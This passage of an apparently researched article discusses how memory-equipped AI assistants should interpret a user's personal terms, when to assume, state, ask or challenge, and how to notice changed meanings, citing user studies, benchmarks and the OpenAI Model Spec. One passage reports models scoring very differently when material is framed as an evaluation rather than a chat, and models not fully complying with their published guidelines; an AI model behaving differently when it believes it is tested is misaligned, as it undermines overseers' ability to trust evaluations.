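| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

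People who answered questions were also more satisfied, although their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and few thought answering took much extra effort. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would see the benefits of asking but not the drop in checking.

The questions do not seem to have made people worse at telling good responses from bad ones. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct responses and 13 for faulty ones, so the gap between them hardly changed. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the responses in this group followed preferences participants had just given, while the other group got options chosen at random.

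Two thirds of the responses in the experiment were faulty, and a good assistant should do much better. If only one response in ten were faulty and people accepted faulty and correct responses at the same rates as in the experiment, clarifying questions would raise the number of faulty responses accepted from about 4 to 5 in every 100 responses, and the number of correct ones from 55 to 68. That would be worthwhile for planning dinner, but not if the extra mistake is a tax return sent to the wrong person.

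The location of the fault made a clearer difference. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a response with a fault in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They also pointed out the fault less often when a question had covered that part, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

Dana could make the same mistake after confirming that "the boys" are her accountants. If the assistant then addresses the email correctly but attaches February's invoice instead of March's, she may not open the attachment, because she has just dealt with the part about the accountants. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant do extra checks of its own on the parts it has asked about.

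The paper offers two main explanations for the effect. Answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, or people may look less closely at a response that visibly follows their wishes. The experiment can't distinguish between them. If the second is right, avoiding questions would not solve the problem, because an assistant that used Dana's terms correctly from memory would also make her less careful.

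The researchers had prepared the responses in advance, and the result had no lasting consequences for anyone. The questions were about preferences, which have no wrong answers, but Dana knows the right answer to a question about "the boys." Her reply should therefore remove one source of error completely, which the preference questions could not do. It could also make her feel even more strongly that the matter is closed.

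### Good questions and poor ones

Users can want clarifying questions but find too many at once overwhelming. One participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) complained that the coding tool Cursor "just takes your command as law and doesn't really ask any clarifications". In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 6 of 15 people looking for health information got stuck on how to word their requests and handed the problem to the assistant, for example by telling it to ask everything it needed to know. When it replied with an overwhelming list, they asked for one question at a time instead.

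How people feel about being asked a clarifying question depends heavily on the question. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people do web searches, some with a panel of questions above the results. For a search about the city of Bellevue in Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", while a poor one asked what the person would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

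| Questions shown during the search | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 |
| One for every search, including at least one good one | 3.32 |

People were no more satisfied when they got a clarifying question with every search than when they got none, even if some of the questions were good. A good question also did not fully make up for an earlier poor one. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in those sessions, compared with 3.33 when both questions were good. These differences are small compared with the variation in individual ratings, and the study used only four search tasks, so the order of the results is more useful than the exact numbers.

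The hospital question was poor because the assistant had assumed the wrong Bellevue. "How old are the boys?" would have the same fault if Dana meant her accountants by "the boys". She would have to correct the assumption before getting any help, and the assistant would have used up her patience without learning what it needed.

Questions also need to be easy to find. In one study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a health assistant put its questions at the end or in the middle of long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants answered them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". In an earlier study with shorter answers, nearly everyone replied.

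Clarifying questions are most useful to people with unusual habits. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses how much an AI system should ask before it writes something and how much it should infer from preferences that tend to go together. It shows that asking can reduce the systematic bias that comes with inference. A question about "the boys" is therefore more useful with Dana than with most users.

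### Which questions memory can remove

A good memory should at least stop an assistant from asking users for something they have already told it. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that stores every reply from the user word for word, separately from facts it has looked up. Before the agent asks a question, a second call to the same model checks the question against this record and can approve, reword or block it.

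With the same limit on questions, this check reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss in task performance. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without the memory, the check removed good and bad questions alike. The record lasted only one session, so the experiment doesn't show how well the check would work over months.

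The check also blocked some questions it should have let through. On shopping tasks, it mistook options listed on a product page for things the user had said they wanted. An assistant could make the same mistake with Dana if it found two accountants in her address book and took this as evidence that she meant them.

Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *iPrefBench* whether agents can tell what they know from what they still need to ask. They gave seven agents 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, along with a history of 3,051 things the user had done. One request was "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history shows which restaurant the user means, but only the user can say what time to book and for how many people.

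The best agent asked for only 44% of the details it could not have known. Between 23% and 40% of what the agents asked for was unnecessary or repeated.

Agents that saw more history asked fewer questions, and a larger share of them were necessary. But the agents did not get better at noticing what was missing. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, asked for 34% of the missing details with less history and 21% with all of it.

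Ning and colleagues then told two agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85% of the missing details, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. However, the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. Telling an assistant to ask more can therefore improve the result, but the user has to deal with more unnecessary questions.

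Dana's term could lead to the same oversight. If she writes "book lunch with the boys on Thursday", the assistant can look up whom to invite in a confirmed memory entry. The entry doesn't include a time or a restaurant, but after resolving the odd-looking phrase, the assistant may choose both without asking.

### Remembering how someone likes to be asked

Some people would rather answer three questions than fix one mistake, while others would rather fix the mistake. An assistant with memory could learn which Dana prefers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark, MemPABench. Its four simulated users are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with the names changed so that models could not rely on prior knowledge of the characters.

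Each user had 14 kinds of preference, with separate settings for work and personal life. Some concerned when the assistant should ask, confirm or act alone, and others concerned things like its tone and how much of its reasoning to show. The users went through 99 sessions over four simulated months and revealed their preferences mostly by reacting to what the assistant did. Five of each user's preferences changed during that time.

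Li and colleagues tried four language models with each type of memory:

| Memory | Chose the right setting | Right for both work and personal life, where these differed | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 22% | 11% |
| Search of raw messages | 50% | 21% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 50% | 22% | 14% |
| MemOS | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| A file the assistant reads in full | 59% | 14% | 25% |
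| Told the right setting | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Random choices would have been right 45% of the time. The three systems that searched their memories (raw messages, Mem0 and MemOS) did no better than a system with no memory, because they looked for text similar to the user's latest message. These searches found earlier conversations about the same subject but rarely what the user had thought of the assistant's behaviour. In a sample of 334 cases, the model received a relevant preference only 7 times. In one case, the search of raw messages found a reminder that the assistant had sent unprompted but not the user's objection to it.

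Dana's complaints could get lost in the same way. If she writes "stop asking me who the boys are" in March and "email the boys about Thursday" in June, a search in June may bring back old emails about Thursdays and miss the complaint. Attaching the complaint to the memory entry for "the boys" would solve this, because the assistant would see it whenever it looked up the phrase.

The file did better because the assistant read all of it every time, and it contained a relevant preference in 54% of sampled cases. But the assistant applied preferences too widely. In a personal session, one user asked it to deal with one task at a time. The file listed this as a general rule, so the assistant usually followed it in work sessions too, where the user wanted something different. When a user's work and personal preferences differed, the assistant applied the preference from one setting in the other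 27% of the time.

An assistant should therefore remember Dana's tolerance for questions, but record it as narrowly as she expressed it. "Don't ask who the boys are in messages about invoices" is a fair record of her complaint. A broader entry, such as "Dana dislikes questions", would misrepresent it and discourage the assistant from asking about the £300 for the school trip. The assistant should also date the entry, because her tolerance may change after a bad mistake, and treat one ignored question as weak evidence of any preference.

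An assistant that remembers the preference may still not act on it. Even when Li and colleagues told models exactly how a user wanted to be asked for information, the models often asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions. If Dana says she would rather answer a question than correct a draft, the designer still has to check that the assistant asks her.

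## Choosing whether to assume, confirm, ask or challenge

Even if Dana would rather answer a question than correct a draft, she won't want to be asked before every email to "the boys". Whether a question is worth her time depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong and how much trouble a mistake would cause. A designer can combine the two by comparing how much trouble each response would cause on average over many similar occasions.

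The idea comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper about a Microsoft program called LookOut. LookOut read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and start filling in an appointment. Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it would be for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of filling one in is:

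p × u(acting when the user wants it) + (1 − p) × u(acting when the user doesn't)

Similar formulas give values for asking and for doing nothing, and the best option is the one with the highest value. When LookOut calculated that the user almost certainly wanted an appointment, it acted without asking, because a question would only have slowed things down. When the probability was lower, it asked, because an unwanted question is usually less of a nuisance than an unwanted appointment.

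The choice is slightly different with a shared term. Dana has already asked for something, so doing nothing isn't an option. The assistant knows she wants help but is unsure what she means. Horvitz's formulas also leave out the option of stating an assumption, although LookOut came close by showing users the details it had guessed and letting them make changes before saving.

### The rule and an example

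The rule for a shared term needs five quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the stored reading is right.
- **L** is the loss if it is wrong and nobody catches the mistake in time.
- **c** is the cost of a question.
- **s** is the cost of a stated assumption.
- **d** is the chance that the user catches an error in a stated assumption before it does any harm.

If a correct reading causes no loss and a wrong one causes a loss of L, then assuming causes an average loss of (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability that the reading is correct. Stating the assumption causes a loss of s every time, but the user catches a share d of the errors, so only the rest lead to the loss L. Asking a question causes a loss of c every time, and the rule is based on the assumption that the answer settles the matter.

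assume = (1 − p) × L

state = s + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

ask = c

The options are easiest to compare in minutes of Dana's time. Suppose the assistant is 90% likely to be right about "the boys" (p = 0.9). Answering a question takes her half a minute (c = 0.5), reading a stated assumption takes six seconds (s = 0.1), and she catches 60% of wrong assumptions (d = 0.6). These figures are illustrative.

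| Task for "the boys" | L | Assume | State | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email draft that Dana will read before sending | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Assume |
| A shared folder, which she can stop sharing | 8 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.50 | State |
| A tax file that goes out at once | 60 | 6.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | Ask |

Dana can fix a mistake in the draft in a minute, so preventing it isn't worth even six seconds of reading every time. If her sons get access to the folder, she has to remove them, add the accountants and explain what happened, so a short note listing who now has access is worth the few seconds it takes to read. With the tax file, half a minute of her time prevents an average loss of six minutes.

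The 2.50 for the tax file is too low. If the file goes out at once, Dana can't catch the mistake in time, so d is close to zero and a stated assumption takes 6.1 minutes of her time, slightly more than saying nothing. Stating an assumption helps only if the user has a chance to act on it. The assistant could give Dana that chance by waiting ten minutes and showing a cancel button, but she would have to catch more than 93% of the errors for this to take less of her time than a question.

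Minutes are a crude measure of some losses, and an hour is only a stand-in for what Dana would give to keep her sons from reading her tax return. But the designer doesn't need an exact figure. With these values of p, c, s and d, the assistant should assume when the loss is below about 1.7 minutes, state its assumption when the loss is between 1.7 and 10 minutes, and ask when it is greater. It should therefore ask about the tax file even if the loss is really 20 minutes or 2,000 rather than 60.

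### How the choice moves

The same formulas show how sure the assistant has to be for each task:

| Task | Ask if p is | State the assumption if p is | Assume if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft | Never | Below 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| Shared folder | Below 0.875 | Between 0.875 and 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| Tax file, with no chance to catch an error | Below 0.992 | Never | Above 0.992 |

In the earlier example with a weak prior, four clear uses of "the boys" gave an estimate of 0.84. That is just enough for the assistant to assume the meaning for the draft, but it should still ask about the folder. After ten uses the estimate was 0.93, and stating the assumption would be enough for the folder. The same memory entry can therefore justify three different responses, depending on the task and the number of clear uses.

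An assistant that overestimates p asks too rarely. If the true value is 0.8 and the assistant believes 0.9, it will state its assumption about the folder, which loses an average of 0.74 minutes, when a question would have taken 0.5. The loss is much larger if the true value is 0.9 and the assistant believes 0.995. It will then send the tax file without asking and lose an average of six minutes instead of half a minute. An assistant that underestimates p loses at most the time one question takes on each occasion. A low estimate is therefore safer when the designer is unsure of p and the possible loss is large.

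**A lower d** weakens the case for stated assumptions. For the folder, asking becomes better than stating an assumption once Dana catches fewer than half the errors. A stated assumption can be the best response only if d is greater than s ÷ c. Here s ÷ c is 0.2, so if Dana catches fewer than one error in five, the assistant should choose between assuming silently and asking, whatever the size of the loss.

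The 0.6 in the example is probably too high. Without questions, the people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment changed or rejected 61% of faulty responses, but also 39% of correct ones, so they can't have been reacting to the fault every time. Placement matters too, since Dana is more likely to notice "(your accountants)" beside the names on the folder than in the fourth paragraph of a reply.

The harm each choice could do also depends on Dana's circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to act is worse when the user is in a hurry. If Dana is at lunch, asking her about the folder could delay it for an hour. If that delay raises c from 0.5 to 3, the assistant should share the folder and tell her whom it chose, but it should still wait for her answer about the tax file.

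Sometimes the assistant can avoid the choice by leaving the uncertain part of a task to the user. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it just opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, the assistant could write Dana's email, attach the tax return and leave the address line empty. She would then have to fill in the recipients herself, which takes about as long as answering a question but doesn't interrupt her before the work is done.

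The rule treats an answer as final, but people sometimes confirm a wrong suggestion just to get on with things. If one wrong reading in ten remained after the question, asking about the tax file would lose an average of 1.1 minutes instead of 0.5, still far less than assuming would. The rule also doesn't account for the fact that people tend to check the rest of the work less carefully after answering a question.

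### Where p comes from

The assistant can make a first estimate of p, the probability that its reading is right, by counting past uses. It should then adjust the estimate for the topic of the message and lower it as the last confirmation gets older. A designer could also have the model estimate p directly. Either way, someone has to check the estimates against what users meant. An assistant is calibrated if the readings it rates at 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

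LookOut shows one way to collect the evidence. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from the user's actions. If the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading an email, LookOut saved that email as an example that called for scheduling. An assistant could similarly record each estimate for "the boys" and whether Dana kept the recipients, changed them or said it had the wrong people.

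But silence is harder to interpret here than it was for LookOut. A user who didn't open the calendar probably didn't want it, whereas Dana may leave a wrong reading in place because she hasn't noticed it. A log that counts every uncorrected reading as correct will overstate the assistant's accuracy. Suppose the assistant gave each of 100 readings a 0.94 probability of being right, and users corrected six of them. The estimate would seem exactly right, but if users catch only 60% of errors, about ten readings were wrong and the true figure is 0.9. For a task with a loss of 12 minutes, the assistant would state its assumption at 0.94 but should ask at 0.9.

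The assistant could check more reliably by asking about a small random sample of the readings it would otherwise assume. If it asked once in every 50 uses, the questions would add an average of just over half a second per use, and the answers would reveal mistakes that users had missed. Dana might find the question odd, so the assistant could explain that it is checking something it normally takes for granted.

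One user won't provide enough cases to test the assistant's confidence estimates. Dana might use "the boys" 40 times a year, and a 0.9 estimate predicts only four errors in that time, too few for a proper test. The designer can pool records from many users who have agreed to it, because checking how far to trust the estimates doesn't require applying Dana's meanings to anyone else. It helps to check nicknames for people separately from names for files, because an assistant that is right 98% of the time about files and 70% about people would look acceptable on average but still send things to the wrong person too often.

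### Wording the question

How much effort a question demands depends partly on its form. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues studied about 48 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases in which someone asked a speaker to fix a problem of hearing or understanding, about one every 1.4 minutes.

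Nearly all the requests took one of three forms. An open request, such as "Huh?", shows only that there is a problem. A restricted request, such as "Who?", shows which part of the message caused it. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", suggests an answer for the speaker to confirm.

In all 12 languages, people tended to use the most specific form of request they could. They chose an open request 78% of the time when noise had interfered with the speaker's words, compared with 39% in ordinary conditions. This makes sense because someone who missed the whole sentence can't ask about one word of it. The tendency has many exceptions, though, since people often chose open requests even in ordinary conditions.

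A specific request for clarification takes more effort to make and less to answer. "Huh?" is short, but the other person usually has to repeat everything. A restricted offer takes longer to say but needs only a "yes" in reply. Dingemanse and colleagues found that the request and answer together were on average about as long as the remark that caused the trouble.

An assistant has even more reason to be specific, because writing a longer question takes it almost no effort and Dana's typed message always arrives complete. "The accountants?" is better than "Who do you mean?" because she can answer with one word and see that the assistant remembers her explanation. If the suggestion is wrong, she learns what the assistant misunderstood.

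The weakness of a confirming question is that "yes" is the easiest reply. When Dana mentions "the boys" in connection with the tax file, the assistant should ask "Your accountants or your sons?" so that she has to choose. It should offer only plausible readings, because a made-up alternative wastes her time. If it has no idea who the boys are, it should ask an open question rather than imply that it knows.

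*On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* lists five common ways to ask for clarification in English. If Dana says "remind the boys about Thursday", an assistant using them could reply "What?", "Who?", "Remind who?", "The boys?" or "You mean your accountants?" An assistant should avoid "The boys?" in a text chat because, without a tone of voice, Dana can't tell whether it doesn't know who they are or objects to what she calls them.

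If an action is sensitive or hard to reverse, the question should also describe the action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls for a clear outline of what information the assistant will send and who will receive it. OpenAI also prefers everyday expressions of doubt, such as "I think", to percentages, unless someone asks for a number. So the assistant should use p in its calculations but leave it out of its reply to Dana.

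| Response | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Assume (email draft) | "I've drafted the email to the boys." The accountants' addresses appear at the top. |
| State (shared folder) | "I've shared the March folder with the boys (your accountants). You can stop sharing it here." |
| Ask (tax file) | "I'm about to send your tax return, and I can't recall it afterwards. Should it go to your accountants or your sons?" |
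| Ask (no record of the term) | "I don't have a note of who the boys are. Who should get this?" |

### When to challenge the term itself

The expected-cost rule applies when the assistant is unsure what Dana means. Sometimes the assistant should question her choice of word even when they both understand it, because the word could still cause trouble.

**Other people may read a shared term differently.** In an ordinary letter to a publisher, the assistant can write "my accountants" instead of "the boys" and let Dana see the change in the draft. It needs to challenge her only when she has chosen the wording deliberately or when the change affects the substance. Suppose she adds "the boys will handle repayments" to a contract. The publisher won't know who they are, and a court might not either. The assistant could write, "The contract should say who 'the boys' are. Do you want to name the accountancy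 firm, or do you mean the two of them personally?" This challenges the term and also raises a decision Dana may not have realised she was making.

**A standard name can matter for safety.** Suppose Dana calls every painkiller "aspirin", and her usual one is paracetamol. If she says "I've run out of aspirin", the assistant can accept the word without comment. But if she asks how many aspirin she can take in a day, the answer depends on which drug she has, and remembering what she usually buys isn't enough to identify it. The assistant should ask her to read the name on the packet. In a similar example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name rather than guess that it looks like ibuprofen.

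The risk is greater if somebody else acts on the word. If Dana leaves the babysitter a note that says "give him an aspirin if his head hurts", the babysitter may give him actual aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. The assistant should write the drug's proper name in the note and tell Dana why it changed the word. She can keep saying "aspirin" in conversation, but the assistant should use the proper name whenever it gives a dose.

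**The label may carry a judgement.** Brennan and Clark describe a trial over an abortion in which one side said "baby" and the other said "fetus". The lawyers all knew what both words referred to. But a conceptual pact is an agreement about how to see something as well as what to call it, so neither side could adopt the other's word without conceding part of the case.

Dana might call a client who pays late "the crook". The assistant needs to know who she means, but it can find his invoices without objecting to the name and write "the client" in its own replies. It should challenge the word if Dana wants to use it in a letter to his employer, because she would be accusing him of dishonesty and may only be able to prove that he pays late.

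The name could also bias the assistant's advice. If Dana asks whether "the crook" has broken their agreement, the answer should depend on the agreement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and not to infer that request from what they think the user wants to hear. The assistant should use the stored nickname only to identify whom Dana means. If it treated the nickname as a request to take her side, one angry remark would keep biasing its advice.

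The assistant should challenge a term only when it has a reason to want a different word, and it should give that reason along with an alternative. If it questions "the boys" out of mild curiosity, Dana may drop a phrase she likes, as Brennan's users dropped "college". If she decides to keep the phrase for a particular purpose, the assistant should record that decision so that it doesn't raise the same objection next week. A new danger, such as the babysitter's note, is still a good reason to raise it again.

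### The developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 comes close to stating the expected-cost rule when it tells the model to weigh "the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". The model should first look for missing information in the context, in files or on the web. Instead of asking a trivial question, it should make an assumption the user can correct. It should take more care to avoid mistakes it can't undo, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse.

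In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. OpenAI marks it as a mistake to ask which Rochester before answering. In another example, a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, and the model should ask which of three sports teams they mean. But if its memory shows that the user supports the San Francisco Giants, it can give that team's roster.

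Memory has raised p, and the loss is small because a user who meant the other Giants can ask again. The reply also names the team, so the user can see the assumption. A memory that Dana calls her accountants "the boys" also raises p, but the loss is still large because if the assistant sends her tax return to her sons by mistake, she can't undo the disclosure.

OpenAI also warns that too many confirmations for trivial actions could train people to approve everything automatically. A designer who applies the expected-cost rule to each question separately will overlook this effect. Each unnecessary question about a draft makes Dana's later approvals slightly less reliable, including the one for the tax file. This is a reason to set c a little higher than the time she takes to answer.

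The section on clarifying questions is a guideline, the weakest kind of default in the Spec, so users and developers can easily change it. If Dana writes "just guess, I'll fix it", ChatGPT should ask her fewer clarifying questions. Neither the section nor its examples explain how to distinguish a reading she has confirmed from one the model inferred. A designer has to add a way to do this, because the two kinds of reading should have different values of p.

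OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America reports that the Spec has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

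Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In his summary, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, cover several readings of an ambiguous one if it can, and seek clarification where needed. It should use what it knows about the user, but not generalise too far from it or let it override the details of the current request. Following that last point would have helped with the £300 for the school trip, where the assistant let an accurate memory override what Dana had just written.

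Mowshowitz also reports that the model should work in such information "silently or naturally" when possible. This suits the email draft, since the reply doesn't need to begin with "I remember that you call your accountants the boys". It suits the folder less well, because Dana can't correct the assistant's interpretation if she can't see it. The assistant can still show its interpretation naturally by saying "Shared with your accountants", without mentioning memory.

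Some information that the assistant can show Dana should not go to other people. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example from the new Spec in which a user asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy that the user had mentioned in another conversation. For the same reason, when the assistant states an assumption, it should do so in its reply to Dana, not in the message it sends for her. A message to her accountants, for example, should not include "the boys (your accountants)" or explain how they got that name.

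The new Spec also lets users explicitly override the rule on side effects, such as sending an email or sharing a file. The rule used to be root-level, so no user could override it. Mowshowitz notes with regret that it is now user-level. If Dana tells ChatGPT to send files to "the boys" without checking, this might count as an override. But she meant her accountants, so the instruction should not cover a message in which "the boys" could be her sons.

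In its constitution, which describes how Claude should act, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Suppose Dana says "remind the boys about Thursday" and Claude has good evidence that she means her accountants. It would be too literal to assume she means her sons because that is what the words normally mean, and too liberal to move Thursday's meeting because she sounds busy.

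This principle helps find the right reading, but on its own it doesn't settle what to do while two readings remain possible. Both of Dana's meanings for "the boys" are reasonable, and neither is more literal in a message about money in March. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue, which may be why the Spec is more useful to a designer looking for a procedure. With either document, the designer still has to decide how serious a mistake would be.

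Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 20 prompts for each rule taken from the published guidelines, and used AI models to judge the responses. GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's rules 79% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time. The prompts were meant to be difficult, and much stronger models have since replaced both. The judges could also be too strict about wording. They marked several responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because the rule called for generic advice and a disclaimer. But when OpenAI published its new Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it.

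## Noticing that a stored meaning has changed

Dana confirmed in June that "the boys" were her accountants. If she hires a new firm in September, the memory entry will look as well supported in October as it did in June. People face the same problem when circumstances change and a name they agreed on no longer fits, and they seem to drop it without much trouble.

*The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts* (Ibarra and Tanenhaus, 2016) reports this kind of change in two experiments. In the first, nine pairs of students built puzzles of a lizard, a grasshopper and a lion without seeing each other's pieces. They first picked pieces out of a bin without knowing what they would build, so they named each piece after its shape. One pair settled on "the wrench" for one piece, but began calling it "the leg" when they started building.

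During the building phase, speakers were more likely to change names that their partner had already accepted, and they more often did so abruptly. For example, a speaker would say "the leg" without first explaining that the piece the pair had been calling "the wrench" was a leg. In 16 cases, a pair switched to a name like "the leg", found that the piece didn't fit, and went back to the old name.

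In the second experiment, 15 pairs moved tiles with pictures of animals around a sliding puzzle. A pair might call a tangram "the camel" for several turns and then uncover a hidden tile with an ordinary drawing of a camel. Speakers added a distinguishing detail to 20% of their references before the second animal appeared and to 53% afterwards. How often they had used the old name made no detectable difference.

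Brennan and Clark's directors, by contrast, were more likely to keep using "pennyloafer" the more they had already used it. But "pennyloafer" still identified the right shoe, whereas a second camel made "the camel" ambiguous. A study of 15 pairs could also have missed a modest effect of repetition. Even so, an assistant shouldn't assume that the meaning of "the boys" is less likely to change because Dana has used it for a long time. Forty successful emails are good evidence of what she meant until now, but she can change the meaning in one message and may not say so.

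### Four kinds of change

A stored meaning can become wrong in several ways, and the assistant needs to know which one has happened. Suppose it has stored that a phrase Dana uses means the accountants, and she once uses the phrase for her sons. If the assistant replaces the old meaning with the new one, it will lose a meaning she still needs.

| Change | Example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
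| The referent changed | Dana has new accountants | She uses "the boys" for the new people and no longer for the old ones |
| The term covers more | A third accountant joins the two she has | She uses it for the newcomer and still includes the other two |
| The setting changed | She starts planning family spending in her work project | The old meaning still holds for invoices but fails for other messages in the same project |
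| She dropped the term | She now writes "my accountants" | She mentions the accountants repeatedly without using the phrase |

**A new referent** needs its own evidence. "I've moved to a new accountancy firm" makes the old meaning doubtful, but it doesn't establish that the new accountants are "the boys". Dana may keep that name for the two she liked, or the new accountants may be women. *TRACE* (2026) describes a way for AI agents to find memories that later events have invalidated. In its method, ruling out an old item does not automatically approve the newer one, which has to pass its own checks.

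A term's meaning can widen without any change to the stored records. Suppose the entry for "the short deck" points to a file, and Dana adds her children's illustrations to that file without renaming it. The assistant will still open the right file, but it may describe the contents wrongly to a publisher. *MemShift* (2026), a test of how well memories survive changes, includes a similar case that it calls redefinition, where a value comes to mean something else while the records stay the same. The assistant can notice the change only by comparing the description in its entry with the file itself.

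**A change of setting** shows up when a stored meaning works in some settings but not in others. If Dana corrects the assistant's reading of "the boys" twice in messages about school and never in messages about tax, the old meaning still holds for tax, but the assistant is applying it too broadly.

A dropped term is the hardest change to notice because the evidence is something the user didn't write. If Dana has had no reason to mention her accountants, the absence of her nickname for them, "the boys", means little. If she used to call them that in 80% of her mentions, five mentions in a row without the phrase would happen by chance only about three times in 10,000 (0.2⁵). If she used it only half the time, the chance would be about 3% (0.5⁵). Both calculations treat the mentions as independent, so five in a single formal letter should count as roughly one.

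Even then, Dana may return to the dropped term, as the students returned to "the wrench". The memory test in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) includes cases where a user states something, changes it and then changes it back. An assistant should therefore stop using a dropped term itself but still recognise it if Dana uses it.

### Stated changes and implied ones

Language models with memory are much better at registering a change when the user announces it. *MemDerive* (2026) asked memory systems the same questions repeatedly while the underlying data changed. The systems kept 91% to 93% of the answers that should have stayed the same, but updated only 36% to 64% of those that should have changed. They handled 82% of the explicit changes correctly and 41% of the implicit ones, though the 82% figure is less certain because there were only 18 explicit changes, compared with 88 implicit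 ones.

The systems usually stored what a new record stated but rarely inferred what else it affected. If Dana writes "I've moved to a new accountancy firm", a system might correct the name of her firm but leave "the boys" linked to two people who no longer work for her. By the last round of questions, the systems were still getting 66 to 79 of the 106 changes wrong.

A larger study of nine models and 27,720 test items reportedly found an even wider gap. According to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), models were almost perfect when users stated that a preference had changed, but got 2.2% to 13.3% right when an event implied it. People got 93.3% right. Barlark is a site written by an AI model, so these second-hand figures deserve less weight than MemDerive's. If they are accurate, the models scored well below chance, which means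 they consistently chose the old answer.

Some models worked out in their reasoning what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that had not. Giving them more time to reason did not solve the problem. When the researchers presented the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, accuracy rose by 52 points, but the models then began to override preferences users had stated explicitly.

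That side effect would matter to Dana, because an assistant that has learned to look for implied changes might decide, after one message about football practice, that "the boys" now means her sons, although she told it in June that it meant her accountants. Designers who try to make an assistant notice more changes also have to measure how often it invents them. The 52 points also suggest that a test written like an exam may badly underestimate how an assistant behaves in a chat.

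### When an old meaning is worse than none

An assistant with an outdated entry for "the boys" can confidently misinterpret the phrase, whereas one with no entry has to rely on the message or ask. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that measures this problem by simulating ten users over periods of up to three months. In the longest version, each user's history contains nearly 2,000 sessions and about 1,170 changes to memory, of which 18% are updates and 19% are deletions.

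Memora's score takes marks away for using outdated information:

score = MPA − λ × (1 − FAA), with a minimum of 0

MPA is the share of required current information that an answer includes. FAA is the share of outdated information that the answer leaves out. λ is the share of the marking criteria that concern outdated information.

Suppose Dana has replaced her two accountants and asks the assistant to email the new ones. The answer should include both new addresses and neither of the old ones, so λ is 0.5. If the assistant writes to all four people, MPA is 1 and FAA is 0, and the score is 0.5. A test that checked only for the right addresses would give it full marks. But an assistant that emailed only one of the new accountants would also score 0.5, and Dana would probably much rather it missed a recipient than sent her finances to a firm she has left. For shared terms, a designer should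 weight errors by the harm they do.

Uddin and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six memory systems. The models often reused invalid memories, and the memory systems helped only marginally. All six systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, to write their answers, so they might do better with a stronger model.

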